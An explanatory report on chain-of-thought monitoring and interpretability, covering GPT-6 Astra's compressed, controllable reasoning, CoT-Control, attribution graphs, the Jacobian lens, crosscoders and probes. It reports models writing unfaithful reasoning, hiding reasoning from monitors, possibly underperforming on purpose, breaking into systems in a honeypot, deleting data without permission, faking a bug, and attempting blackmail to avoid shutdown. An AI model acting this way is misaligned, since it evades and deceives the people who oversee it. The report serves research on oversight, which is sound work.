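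In two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed roughly level. OpenAI points out that these are only two runs and that much longer training could still reduce monitorability.

The researchers trained a family of models, using up to a hundred times as much pretraining computation for the largest as for the smallest, and compared them at equal levels of ability. A small model that reasoned for a long time could roughly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. It also needed more computing power to run and could be slightly less capable. OpenAI calls these drawbacks a *monitorability tax*. The difference in monitorability is what one would expect if a large model does more in its activations for every token it writes. However, the researchers trained each size only once, and the medium-sized model didn't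 fit the trend.

Guan and colleagues concluded that most leading models could be monitored fairly well, but not perfectly. They also warned that monitorability was generally quite low when the chain of thought was short, which turned out to matter for GPT-6 Astra.

### Is the text drifting away from English?

In a November 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that a lot of reinforcement learning might move a model's written reasoning away from legible English. Models were already using some words in idiosyncratic ways, but he thought it was unclear how much this hampered monitoring.

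According to Guan and colleagues, earlier work had described odd grammar and strange tokens in models' reasoning only qualitatively. Their scores measure the effect on monitoring indirectly, because the scores should fall if the odd text hides something the monitor needs. The scores did not fall materially in the two training runs, so any drift toward such text did little to impair monitoring.

Later models write their reasoning in a more clipped style. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes samples from the older GPT-5.5 Thinking that are still easy to follow, such as "We need answer multiple choice." The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested Astra for the same report, found its reasoning more compressed than that of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. People could generally understand Astra's reasoning, but it contained more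 phrases with no clear meaning. AISI expects that some of these phrases would make sense in context. It also has preliminary evidence that Astra's reasoning becomes less legible in the later turns of a long task.

This is evidence of drift between product releases, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the drift, because the models also differ in other ways. A better test would be to compare samples from many points in one training run and ask people to explain them.

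### Can a model control its own reasoning text?

A chain of thought is weaker evidence if the model can control how it looks. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a test of this ability. It pairs over 13,000 existing benchmark problems with instructions about the reasoning text, such as avoiding certain relevant words or writing only in lowercase. For Mara's question, the model might have to work out the change without writing "euros". Controllability is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

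The 13 models in the study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Many wrote that they were breaking the rule and kept breaking it, so they evidently understood it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, and longer reasoning lowered scores. One small open model's score fell to less than a tenth of its starting value during reinforcement learning. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores only slightly.

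OpenAI called these results reassuring, because a model that can't keep its reasoning in lowercase when told to is unlikely to be able to disguise a plan there. But following such instructions is only a stand-in for actually trying to deceive a monitor. In an online discussion of the study, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, one reader noticed that the later, more capable Claude models scored worse and asked whether they might be failing partly on purpose, in which case a low score would be very weak evidence that a model can't control its reasoning.

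The scores of OpenAI's own models soon rose. OpenAI compares them at similar lengths, because long chains of thought are harder to control. These are the results for chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, in order of release:

| Model | Chains of thought that obeyed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 23.2% |

The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives still lower figures for two earlier models, 0.2% for GPT-5.2 Thinking and 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Both figures are for chains of 10,000 characters, a good deal longer than 1,250 tokens, so they don't belong in the same series.

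Astra's gain appears in all three question sets and all eight types of instruction. When OpenAI told it to alternate capital and small letters, it wrote the whole calculation that way without mentioning the rule. When OpenAI told it to think about anything except the question, Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. The text was legible but contained nothing about how Astra had reached that answer. Given the same instruction, GPT-5.5 Thinking and GPT-5.6 Sol both kept reasoning about the question.

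AISI ran its own controllability test and got 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 93% for Astra. The scores depend on the test, but both organisations found a large increase between the two models.

### Astra leaves more out

Astra is also harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol on an extended version of the 2025 evaluations. A monitor that sees only the chain of thought does worse on Astra at most lengths, and so does a monitor that sees everything. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor for both models, so a change of monitor can't explain the drop, but it may be better at reading its own style of reasoning than Astra's.

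Most of the gap in the chain-of-thought scores comes from Astra writing less. Its chains are shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and more likely to omit the evidence the monitor needs. In several tests, the gap mostly disappears when Astra writes as much as its predecessor.

In other tests the gap doesn't close. In one, the model suggests a diagnosis from medical records, and some versions of the question include the patient's own opinion. That opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason, much like the model that copied the teacher's 8. However, Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Astra also tended to describe cheating on impossible programming tasks in milder terms, as a normal way to organise code. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate.

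In separate tests, Astra could sometimes avoid detection when OpenAI told it to. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. On mathematics problems hard enough to need a chain of thought, a monitor that saw everything always noticed what Astra was doing.

As a counterweight, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra behaved better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past programming tasks with both models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without permission, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol.

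These numbers are encouraging but hard to interpret. In 9.6% of cases, Astra's reasoning mentioned that the task might be a test, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Excluding those cases didn't remove the advantage, but a model can detect signs of a test without writing about them. Astra is also harder to monitor, so some of the fall in flags could come from the monitor missing misbehaviour. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, also found high rates of test awareness, and concluded that finding little misbehaviour in its own tests was not substantial evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

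### Who gets to read the reasoning

Outsiders often can't check such results, because companies show them only summaries of the reasoning or nothing at all. Guan and colleagues had to leave recent Gemini and Claude models out of their comparison for this reason. Apollo had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, so it compared Astra with GPT-5.5 instead. In AISI's tests of Astra on long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing.

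This secrecy is partly meant to keep the written reasoning honest. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, mainly to protect it from pressure to make it look acceptable. A company is less tempted to train the reasoning to please users if they never see it. But the public then has to rely on the company's account of what its models write.

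### Three causes, and whether they are recursive

Pachocki's essay, published three days after Astra's release, admits that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring chains of thought is "progressively diminishing". He gives three causes:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI tries not to supervise the reasoning itself, but it has to supervise many of these interactions, and the boundary between them is blurring.
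- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable even when they write no reasoning at all.

Pachocki says that AI usually does the grading when developers train models to behave well, so an earlier model's preferences may shape the messages that a new model writes right beside its reasoning. But human graders would also blur the boundary between messages and reasoning, and the two mix because models are used for more complicated work.

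Models' greater control over their written reasoning and their stronger unwritten reasoning look more like consequences of capability. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Sol, the cheaper model it released 19 days after Astra, on the same types of data as Astra. If controllability came mainly from this shared material, including whatever earlier models contributed, the two models should have similar scores. But GPT-6 Sol's score of 23.2% is much closer to the 16.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which has roughly the same cybersecurity ability, than to Astra's score. This is only suggestive, because it is one comparison between models that may differ in many undisclosed ways.

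OpenAI is still investigating why Astra controls its reasoning so well. This control increased along with Astra's ability to do tasks without a chain of thought. Much of the increase appeared during reinforcement learning, the reverse of what happened to the small open model in March. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes did not cause the increase, and fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning text by grading it.

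Recursive development could still speed up the decline if it produces capable models sooner, and Pachocki expects AI systems to drive more and more of their own development. To separate the effect of capability from the effect of learning from an earlier model's data or grades, researchers would need to compare two equally capable models, only one of which had learned this way.

### What experts expected

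AISI had warned about this kind of decline in May 2026, in *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. The report draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, academia and non-profits. It identifies more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to audit, monitor or investigate AI systems. It describes the chain of thought as the most informative signal that monitors have today, and says it is under significant pressure.

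The report also rates how likely each problem is, based on judgement rather than measurement. In a post about the report, Taylor explains that "likely" means a 55–75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. Some loss of oversight is more probable than any single problem. If five problems each had a 55% chance and were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.45⁵, or about 98%. The real figure would probably be lower because the problems are not independent; more capable models could cause several of them at once.

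UK AISI's summary *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing techniques largely work well for today's systems. It adds that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed, because developers don't routinely track many of the properties oversight depends on. Four months later, OpenAI wrote that it would probably soon be much less confident in detecting many forms of misbehaviour if future models declined as much as Astra had.

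The experts disagreed about whether latent reasoning will replace written reasoning, which would remove one of the strongest sources of oversight. They also disagreed about whether watching a model's actions is enough to prevent harm, and Astra's results give some support to both sides. OpenAI found that many highly destructive actions are recognisable from the actions alone, but that a model deliberately doing poor work can look just like one making honest mistakes.

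Another dispute is over *honeypots*, which are staged opportunities to misbehave. In one OpenAI honeypot, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into a system outside its task in 59.6% of cases, and Astra never did. This could mean that Astra stays within limits more reliably, or that it detected the test. When Astra's written reasoning mentioned being tested, it was mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, which is some evidence against the second explanation. But a model that writes down less of its reasoning could have detected the honeypot without mentioning it.

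## How far can a finished model be explained afterwards?

Astra's written reasoning may never show whether it recognised OpenAI's honeypot as a test, but researchers can also look for the answer in the finished model's activations. They don't need a record of how the developers built the model, so in principle the same tools work on the first model in a lineage and on the tenth. So far, these tools explain only a minority of what a model does, and the explanations that are easiest to read tend to be hard to check.

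### Tracing one answer through the network

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's method for explaining how a language model produced a particular token. The first step is to build a *replacement model*, in which features replace the neurons. The features come from a *transcoder*, which learns to predict a layer's neuron outputs from their inputs, using a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder can't replace the neurons, because it only re-expresses the activations at one point in the network. In Anthropic's transcoder, a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the neurons' output at that layer and all later ones.

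The researchers then explain a single answer in five steps:

1. They run the prompt through the original model and adapt the replacement to that prompt. They copy the original's attention patterns and add a correction, called an *error node*, wherever the features fail to reproduce the neurons' output. The two models now give exactly the same answer.
2. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. This is the feature's strength times the weight that connects the two. The result is an *attribution graph*, a diagram with arrows that lead from the prompt through the features to the answer.
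3. They remove the parts that matter least, because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the features and other nodes, and the graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
4. They read texts that activate the remaining features, label the features and group similar ones together.
5. They suppress or boost these groups in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

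*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised this answer, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital. The graph contained both a shortcut from Dallas to Austin and a path through features for Texas. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

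Ameisen and colleagues also traced how the model calculates 36 + 59. One path through the network works out the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Another path estimates that the sum is around 92. Together they give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence, so it had kept the estimate of the size but lost the correct last digit. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, which nobody could neatly explain.

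The small network that Nanda and colleagues studied added numbers by one exact procedure. Haiku combines several rough rules, which are harder to label. The researchers who studied Haiku could test every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99, which exposed mistakes in labels based only on ordinary text. For example, they had mislabelled a feature for "6 + 9" as "the sum ends in 5". They expect worse problems with features for refusing a request, for which no complete test exists.

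### How much do the graphs explain?

Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The one-quarter figure is their impression from prompts they chose, not a measured share of the model's behaviour.

Without corrections for a specific prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They had excluded prompts where the original was very confident, which would have been easier to match. The features missed about 11.5% of the neurons' output in the small model and 21.7% in Haiku, although the replacement for Haiku had three times as many features. This suggests that more capable models are harder to capture with features, but the researchers compared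 only two models and did not design the comparison to test the effect of size.

The largest gap in these graphs is that they don't explain attention. Suppose a multiple-choice question asks when the Second World War ended, and option B is 1945. The graph shows that the model answers "B" because a feature for text after "(B)" is active. It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because attention picks out the correct option and the method takes the attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts.

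A more basic objection is that the replacement might reach the same answer as the original in a different way, so the researchers test their graphs on the original model. The influence of one feature on another in the graph predicted the effect of disabling the first feature well, with a rank correlation of 0.72. But the replacement's predictions were much worse many layers after a change. Some tests also succeed automatically, because the method holds part of the network at values that agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore put most weight on changes in the model's answer, such as from Austin to Sacramento.

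Labelling and grouping the features in one graph can also take a researcher one to two hours. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave this job to GPT-5 mini. They tested it on 100 questions like the one about Dallas, using graphs of the small open model Gemma-2-2B. GPT-5 mini found the intermediate step for 97 of the questions and cost about five cents per graph.

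The researchers then searched without a particular question in mind. GPT-5 mini annotated 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-5.4 helped narrow them down to ten, and the researchers found two of these interesting. In one, features for rivers were active as the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The sentence had not mentioned water, so the model may already have been preparing to name a river. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to reveal the structure already known to researchers. Automation makes the graphs much easier to read, but they still leave out the same information.

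### Concepts a model is ready to put into words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al.), which describes a method for finding the concepts that a model could put into words at a given moment, whether or not it does so. The method doesn't try to trace every step of the model's computation.

Their tool, the *Jacobian lens*, uses calculus to estimate how a small change to an activation would affect what the model writes at that point and later. They average this over 1,000 texts to get a table J for each layer. For an activation h, the lens then gives every token in the vocabulary a score:

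lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

W is the table the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for tokens. The norm step rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over many texts shows which words the activation generally makes more likely, rather than how the model uses a concept in one particular text.

For example, the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". In the middle layers, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered "6". When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. A tool like this might reveal the 12 in Mara's calculation even if the model writes only "8".

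Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swap on 50 questions that need an unstated intermediate step. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new concept in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 did so in 70%.

A successful swap doesn't show that the lens has found the part of the activations that matters most. The researchers therefore built a second representation of each concept without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the concept. They split each of these representations into a part that a few lens directions can express, called the *J-space* part, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the variation.

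| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the answer changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| The lens direction for the concept | 60% |
| The J-space part of the second representation | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held fixed | 6% |

The small J-space part produced most of the effect, and most of the remainder's effect also passed through it. This is strong evidence because the second representation did not come from the lens.

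The "global workspace" in the title comes from a neuroscience theory that a person becomes conscious of information when it enters a shared store that many processes in the brain can use. Gurnee and colleagues use the term to mean that many computations can use the same representation, and they take no position on whether Claude has experiences. After they swapped "France" for "China", for instance, the model gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such tasks, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words, so the lens may be less reliable for sums than the example with 21, 42 and 49 suggests.

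The lens also misses much of what happens in the model. The J-space never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in a model's activations, and the lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It can only name concepts that fit into a single token. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model said the passage was French and named Victor Hugo as an author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So the model also uses information about the language in a way that doesn't depend on what the lens reads.

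Removing the strongest J-space directions at each token had similarly uneven effects. The heaviest removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely affected scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests. Performance on mathematics fell much less when the model could write a chain of thought, which supports the idea that written text can stand in for working memory. Anthropic writes in its summary that the J-space is not involved in most of what a language model does.

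### Looking for what a model leaves unsaid

The lens can help with the problem that honeypots raise. In one of Anthropic's test scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant. It learns that an executive plans to shut it down that day and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

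This shows that recognising a test can suppress misbehaviour, which researchers can rarely establish from a model's text alone. Recognition was not the only reason for the good behaviour, since Sonnet 4.5 still refused in 93% of runs. The text was also informative, since the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 71% of the original runs but in only 3% after the change.

The lens is more informative when the model's text doesn't reveal what it is doing. In another evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code and switched to inventing one. The lens showed "panic" as the model made the switch and "fake" as it began to describe adding the bug, before it had written any word that suggested deception.

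Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the lens would reveal all misbehaviour. A model that had practised a harmful behaviour enough might carry it out automatically, just as it continues a Spanish passage, and the lens could miss it. A clean readout is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour than a suspicious one is of misbehaviour.

Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, though *J-Space*, an outside explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, also examined the work. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) describes several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, during which the company revised its report partly in response to their questions. Such scrutiny is useful, but it can't replace repeating the main experiments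 on other companies' models.

### What changed between two models?

If researchers have to explain every new model from scratch, they may never catch up with the developers. In *model diffing*, they try to reuse what they already know by comparing the internals of two related models to find what changed. The simplest way is to subtract one model's activations from the other's, as Blank and colleagues did to find a student model's inherited preference for cats. Subtraction requires the two models to have the same architecture and closely related weights.

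A *crosscoder* can compare models that don't meet these conditions. Researchers run the same text through models A and B and train one auxiliary network on both sets of activations. It produces a single list of features f, from which it has to rebuild the activations of each model:

x̂ᴬ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴬ, and x̂ᴮ = Σ fᵢdᵢᴮ.

Each feature i has a strength fᵢ and two directions, dᵢᴬ for model A and dᵢᴮ for model B. The two directions can have different numbers of entries, so the models' layers need not be the same size. If both directions are long, the models share the feature. If dᵢᴬ has a length of 0.02 and dᵢᴮ a length of 1, the feature belongs almost entirely to B.

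In a standard crosscoder, neither length is exactly 0 in practice, because training rewards every feature for helping to rebuild both models, so researchers have to choose a cutoff. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reserves some features for A, some for B and the rest for both, and fixes each reserved feature's direction in the other model at 0. The features it found this way include one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and one for American exceptionalism in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method can therefore find meaningful differences between models with different architectures, but it is far from listing all of them.

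The crosscoder can learn the same concept twice, once in the features reserved for A and once in those reserved for B, which would make a shared concept look like two differences. Researchers can test for this by checking whether a feature supposedly unique to A is active on the same texts as one supposedly unique to B.

Diffing can carry labels from one generation to the next, but it can't by itself increase the share of a model that people understand. Suppose researchers have reliably labelled 30% of the 100,000 features in an old model, and its successor has just as many features, 90% of them shared. If the labels are spread evenly, the successor starts with 27,000 labelled features, or 27%. To find out what changed, the researchers can concentrate on the 10,000 new features, which saves a lot of work, but the 63,000 shared features that nobody had understood are still unexplained.

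A shared feature may also have a different role in the new model. GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 both compare years, but in different layers, which a list of shared features would not show. General ideas about how models work may carry over better than exact diagrams. *ADAG* (2026) notes that researchers have found very similar two-step circuits for the Dallas question in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. Someone examining a new model therefore has a good idea of what to look for.

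The Jacobian lens allows another kind of comparison, because its results are ordinary words. Gurnee and colleagues compared a Claude model with its version from before fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only the later version showed reactions such as empathy and safety concerns while it was still reading the user's message. Researchers could compare word lists from two unrelated architectures in the same way, using a separate lens for each. No published study appears to have followed a whole lineage with either method.

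### Explanations written by a second network

A person reading feature labels or lists of words still has to work out what they mean together. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained networks to explain a model's activations in ordinary sentences.

A *natural language autoencoder* combines a *verbalizer*, which turns an activation into a written description, with a *reconstructor*, which tries to recover the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered activation is close to the original. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that the information passes through text instead of a list of features. Anthropic reports that the descriptions were uninformative at first and improved along with the reconstructions.

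The verbalizer might read an activation from the middle of Mara's problem and write: "A sum about money. The pens cost 12 euros. The customer is in a hurry." If the reconstructor can recover the activation from this description, the description must contain useful information. Some of its sentences may still be false, because the training score rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require every sentence to be true. The reconstructor may not use the sentence about the hurry, or the two networks may have come to use "hurry" as a private code for something else.

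Editing the description is a better test. Researchers could replace 12 with 15, use the reconstructor to turn the edited description into a new activation, and put that activation into the original model. If the model then answers 5 instead of 8, the original activation did encode the cost of the pens. If the verbalizer made up the sentence about the hurry, deleting it should make no difference. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the work, reports that Anthropic did change the model's outputs by editing descriptions, but only in specific examples. It also warns that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on the layer, so an auditor should look for recurring themes and confirm them by other means.

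Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their findings from audits of Claude as case studies, and say they confirmed them with independent methods. They also gave the tool to *interpretability agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out an investigation of another model, and asked them to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without access to the misaligned model's training data. This matters especially for recursive development, where the training data may be missing or too large for anyone to read. But the researchers knew the right answer because they had planted the problem, whereas in a real audit nobody knows it in advance. It is also unknown what share of a model's behaviour such descriptions cover.

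### Who checks the explainer?

An AI explainer, such as a verbalizer, is itself a black box. If nobody can tell how it arrives at its descriptions, a person who accepts them is trusting the explainer instead of the original model. The Jacobian lens has less of this problem because it is a fixed calculation on the model's own weights and activations. Its output can be misleading but not fabricated. However, it gives only single words, while natural language autoencoders give whole sentences but depend on two further trained networks.

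As with graders that share a bias, a second AI explainer is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar the mistakes of language models are. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts this expected agreement:

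similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of a set of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and they would pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they would agree on about 81.3%. If they agree on 88%, their similarity is (0.88 − 0.813)/(1 − 0.813), or about 0.36. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

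Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. They did not test explanations of activations, so it is uncertain how far these results apply to AI explainers. But the results are a reason to doubt that a panel of leading models would provide independent checks.

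Such errors could matter in the search through 1,000 graphs, where one OpenAI model labelled the features and another chose which graphs the researchers should review. If both models overlooked the same kind of computation, it would be among the 990 graphs that the researchers did not review by hand. Patel and colleagues checked that their scores for the groupings held up with different judges. They could also have reviewed a random sample of the rejected graphs to see how much the filter misses.

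Intervention is a stronger check than a second opinion because the result doesn't depend on any explainer's output. Anyone can see whether the model says "Austin" or "Sacramento". But people have to choose which interventions to try, and an explanation that omits something important gives them no reason to test it. Interventions therefore expose false explanations well but often miss incomplete ones.

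### Complete explanations or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a thorough account of a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for an ambitious programme in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compared the goal to a brain scan that could reveal a model's dangerous tendencies, including ones nobody had thought to look for. He described a race between interpretability and models' growing abilities, and wanted interpretability to be able to detect most problems reliably by 2027.

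Google DeepMind's interpretability team, by contrast, made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority after testing them on a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* that autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' requests than a *probe*, a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues said they had given up on fully reverse-engineering models as their main goal. They proposed starting from a concrete safety problem, trying the simplest method first and judging progress by measurable results on a task. The later study of whether people can read DiffusionGemma's intermediate states is a good example of this approach.

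The argument for the narrower approach is that an incomplete explanation can't rule out a dangerous computation. If the graphs give insight into a quarter of prompts, the danger could be in the other three quarters. A tool that catches one known kind of misuse is useful even if it explains nothing else. The argument for the ambitious approach is that a probe needs labelled examples of whatever it should detect, so nobody can train one for a harmful tendency they haven't imagined. A successor may have inherited such a tendency.

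Google now uses probes in public versions of Gemini, informed by research that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe in *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini*. The paper covers probes designed to detect attempts to misuse the model for cyberattacks. These probes add very little computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. Probes trained on short texts often failed on long ones, so the team had to redesign them. The team got the best results by combining probes with a language model that also judged the text.

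The two sides have moved closer in practice. Anthropic has used the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders to investigate specific suspicions about specific models, which is similar to the work Google DeepMind's team recommends. But unlike a probe, both tools can also find concepts that nobody was looking for. To show that Amodei's goal is within reach, Anthropic would have to measure how many of a model's problems such tools miss. It can do this for problems that researchers plant, but not yet for those that arise on their own.

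## Can models be built so that they and their successors stay readable?

Explaining a finished model is slow and leaves much of it unexplained, so some researchers try to make models readable from the start. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should not rely on black boxes with added explanations for high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model would do the job. An explanation can't match a black box in every case, because then it could replace the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the user usually can't tell which cases those are. Rudin also disputed that readable models must be less accurate. In one of her examples, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted reoffending about as well as a commercial risk score.

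The usual reply is that this works for tables whose columns already mean something, such as a person's age. Text has no such columns, and nobody has written a short list of rules that can hold a conversation or work out Mara's change from any wording of the question. The dispute over language models is therefore about how much ability they lose when they are built to be readable.

Some designs change the basic parts of the network. In a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, each connection applies its own learned curve ψ to its input v, where an ordinary connection would only multiply by a weight. A unit then adds up the results:

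y = ψ₁(v₁) + ψ₂(v₂) + … + ψ_d(v_d).

People can plot each curve and sometimes recognise a formula in it, such as a known law of physics. But Barez and colleagues note that these networks take more resources to train and that nobody has convincingly shown them working at the size of a large language model.

### Networks with most of their weights at zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, kept the transformer architecture but removed nearly all of its connections. After each training step, the OpenAI team kept the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. Starting from a full network, they gradually lowered the share of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. With so few connections, the model can't easily spread a concept across many neurons.

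The models learned to predict Python code. To measure how readable they were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of performance while the rest of the model was frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well.

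The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another identifies which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the text. The researchers chose three circuits because they looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day for each.

One of these explanations also predicted mistakes that nobody had seen yet. The model chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far. Suppose it writes two when the average is above 0.15. In a list of 10 tokens, one open bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model gets both cases right. In a list of 40 tokens, two open brackets give only 0.05, so the explanation predicts that the model will wrongly close just one. The model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did dense models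 of similar ability. Correctly predicting new mistakes is much better evidence that researchers understand the model than a small diagram alone.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as equally capable dense ones, both to train and to run. Chips are built to multiply full tables of numbers and gain little from zeros scattered through them. Gao and colleagues expect some improvement in efficiency, but they think training leading models this way will be infeasible. They also found it hard to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability. In an online post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train special models a downside that the team accepts because the resulting circuits are so clean.

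Sparse models could still help people read dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test, on colons in code. They suggest building a sparse model like this for a narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than covering everything a model does.

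### Are the small circuits real?

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work with models trained on short stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, but the advantage was weaker and less consistent on a third. Drori then tested the circuit search on a nonsense task. The model should continue a phrase like "when Leo went home," with "he", but Drori searched for a circuit that would write "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit with about 30 parts that was right more than 95% of the time, while the sensible version of the task needs about 10 parts.

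The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things. This is possible because disabling parts changes the result. If one part adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5, disabling only the second raises the score by 5. With thousands of parts to choose from, a search can produce almost any answer. One reader of Drori's post suggested disabling random or deliberately awkward selections of the parts outside the circuit, so that a circuit can't depend on one convenient selection.

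In another of Drori's tests, the model had to refer back to the first of two people, who were always of opposite sexes in the examples used for the search. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first person's sex or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. The original model also got 81% of cases right when both people had the same sex, so it can't have been relying on the opposite-sex rule. Yet many of the searches found only circuits that used that rule. Drori blames the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training.

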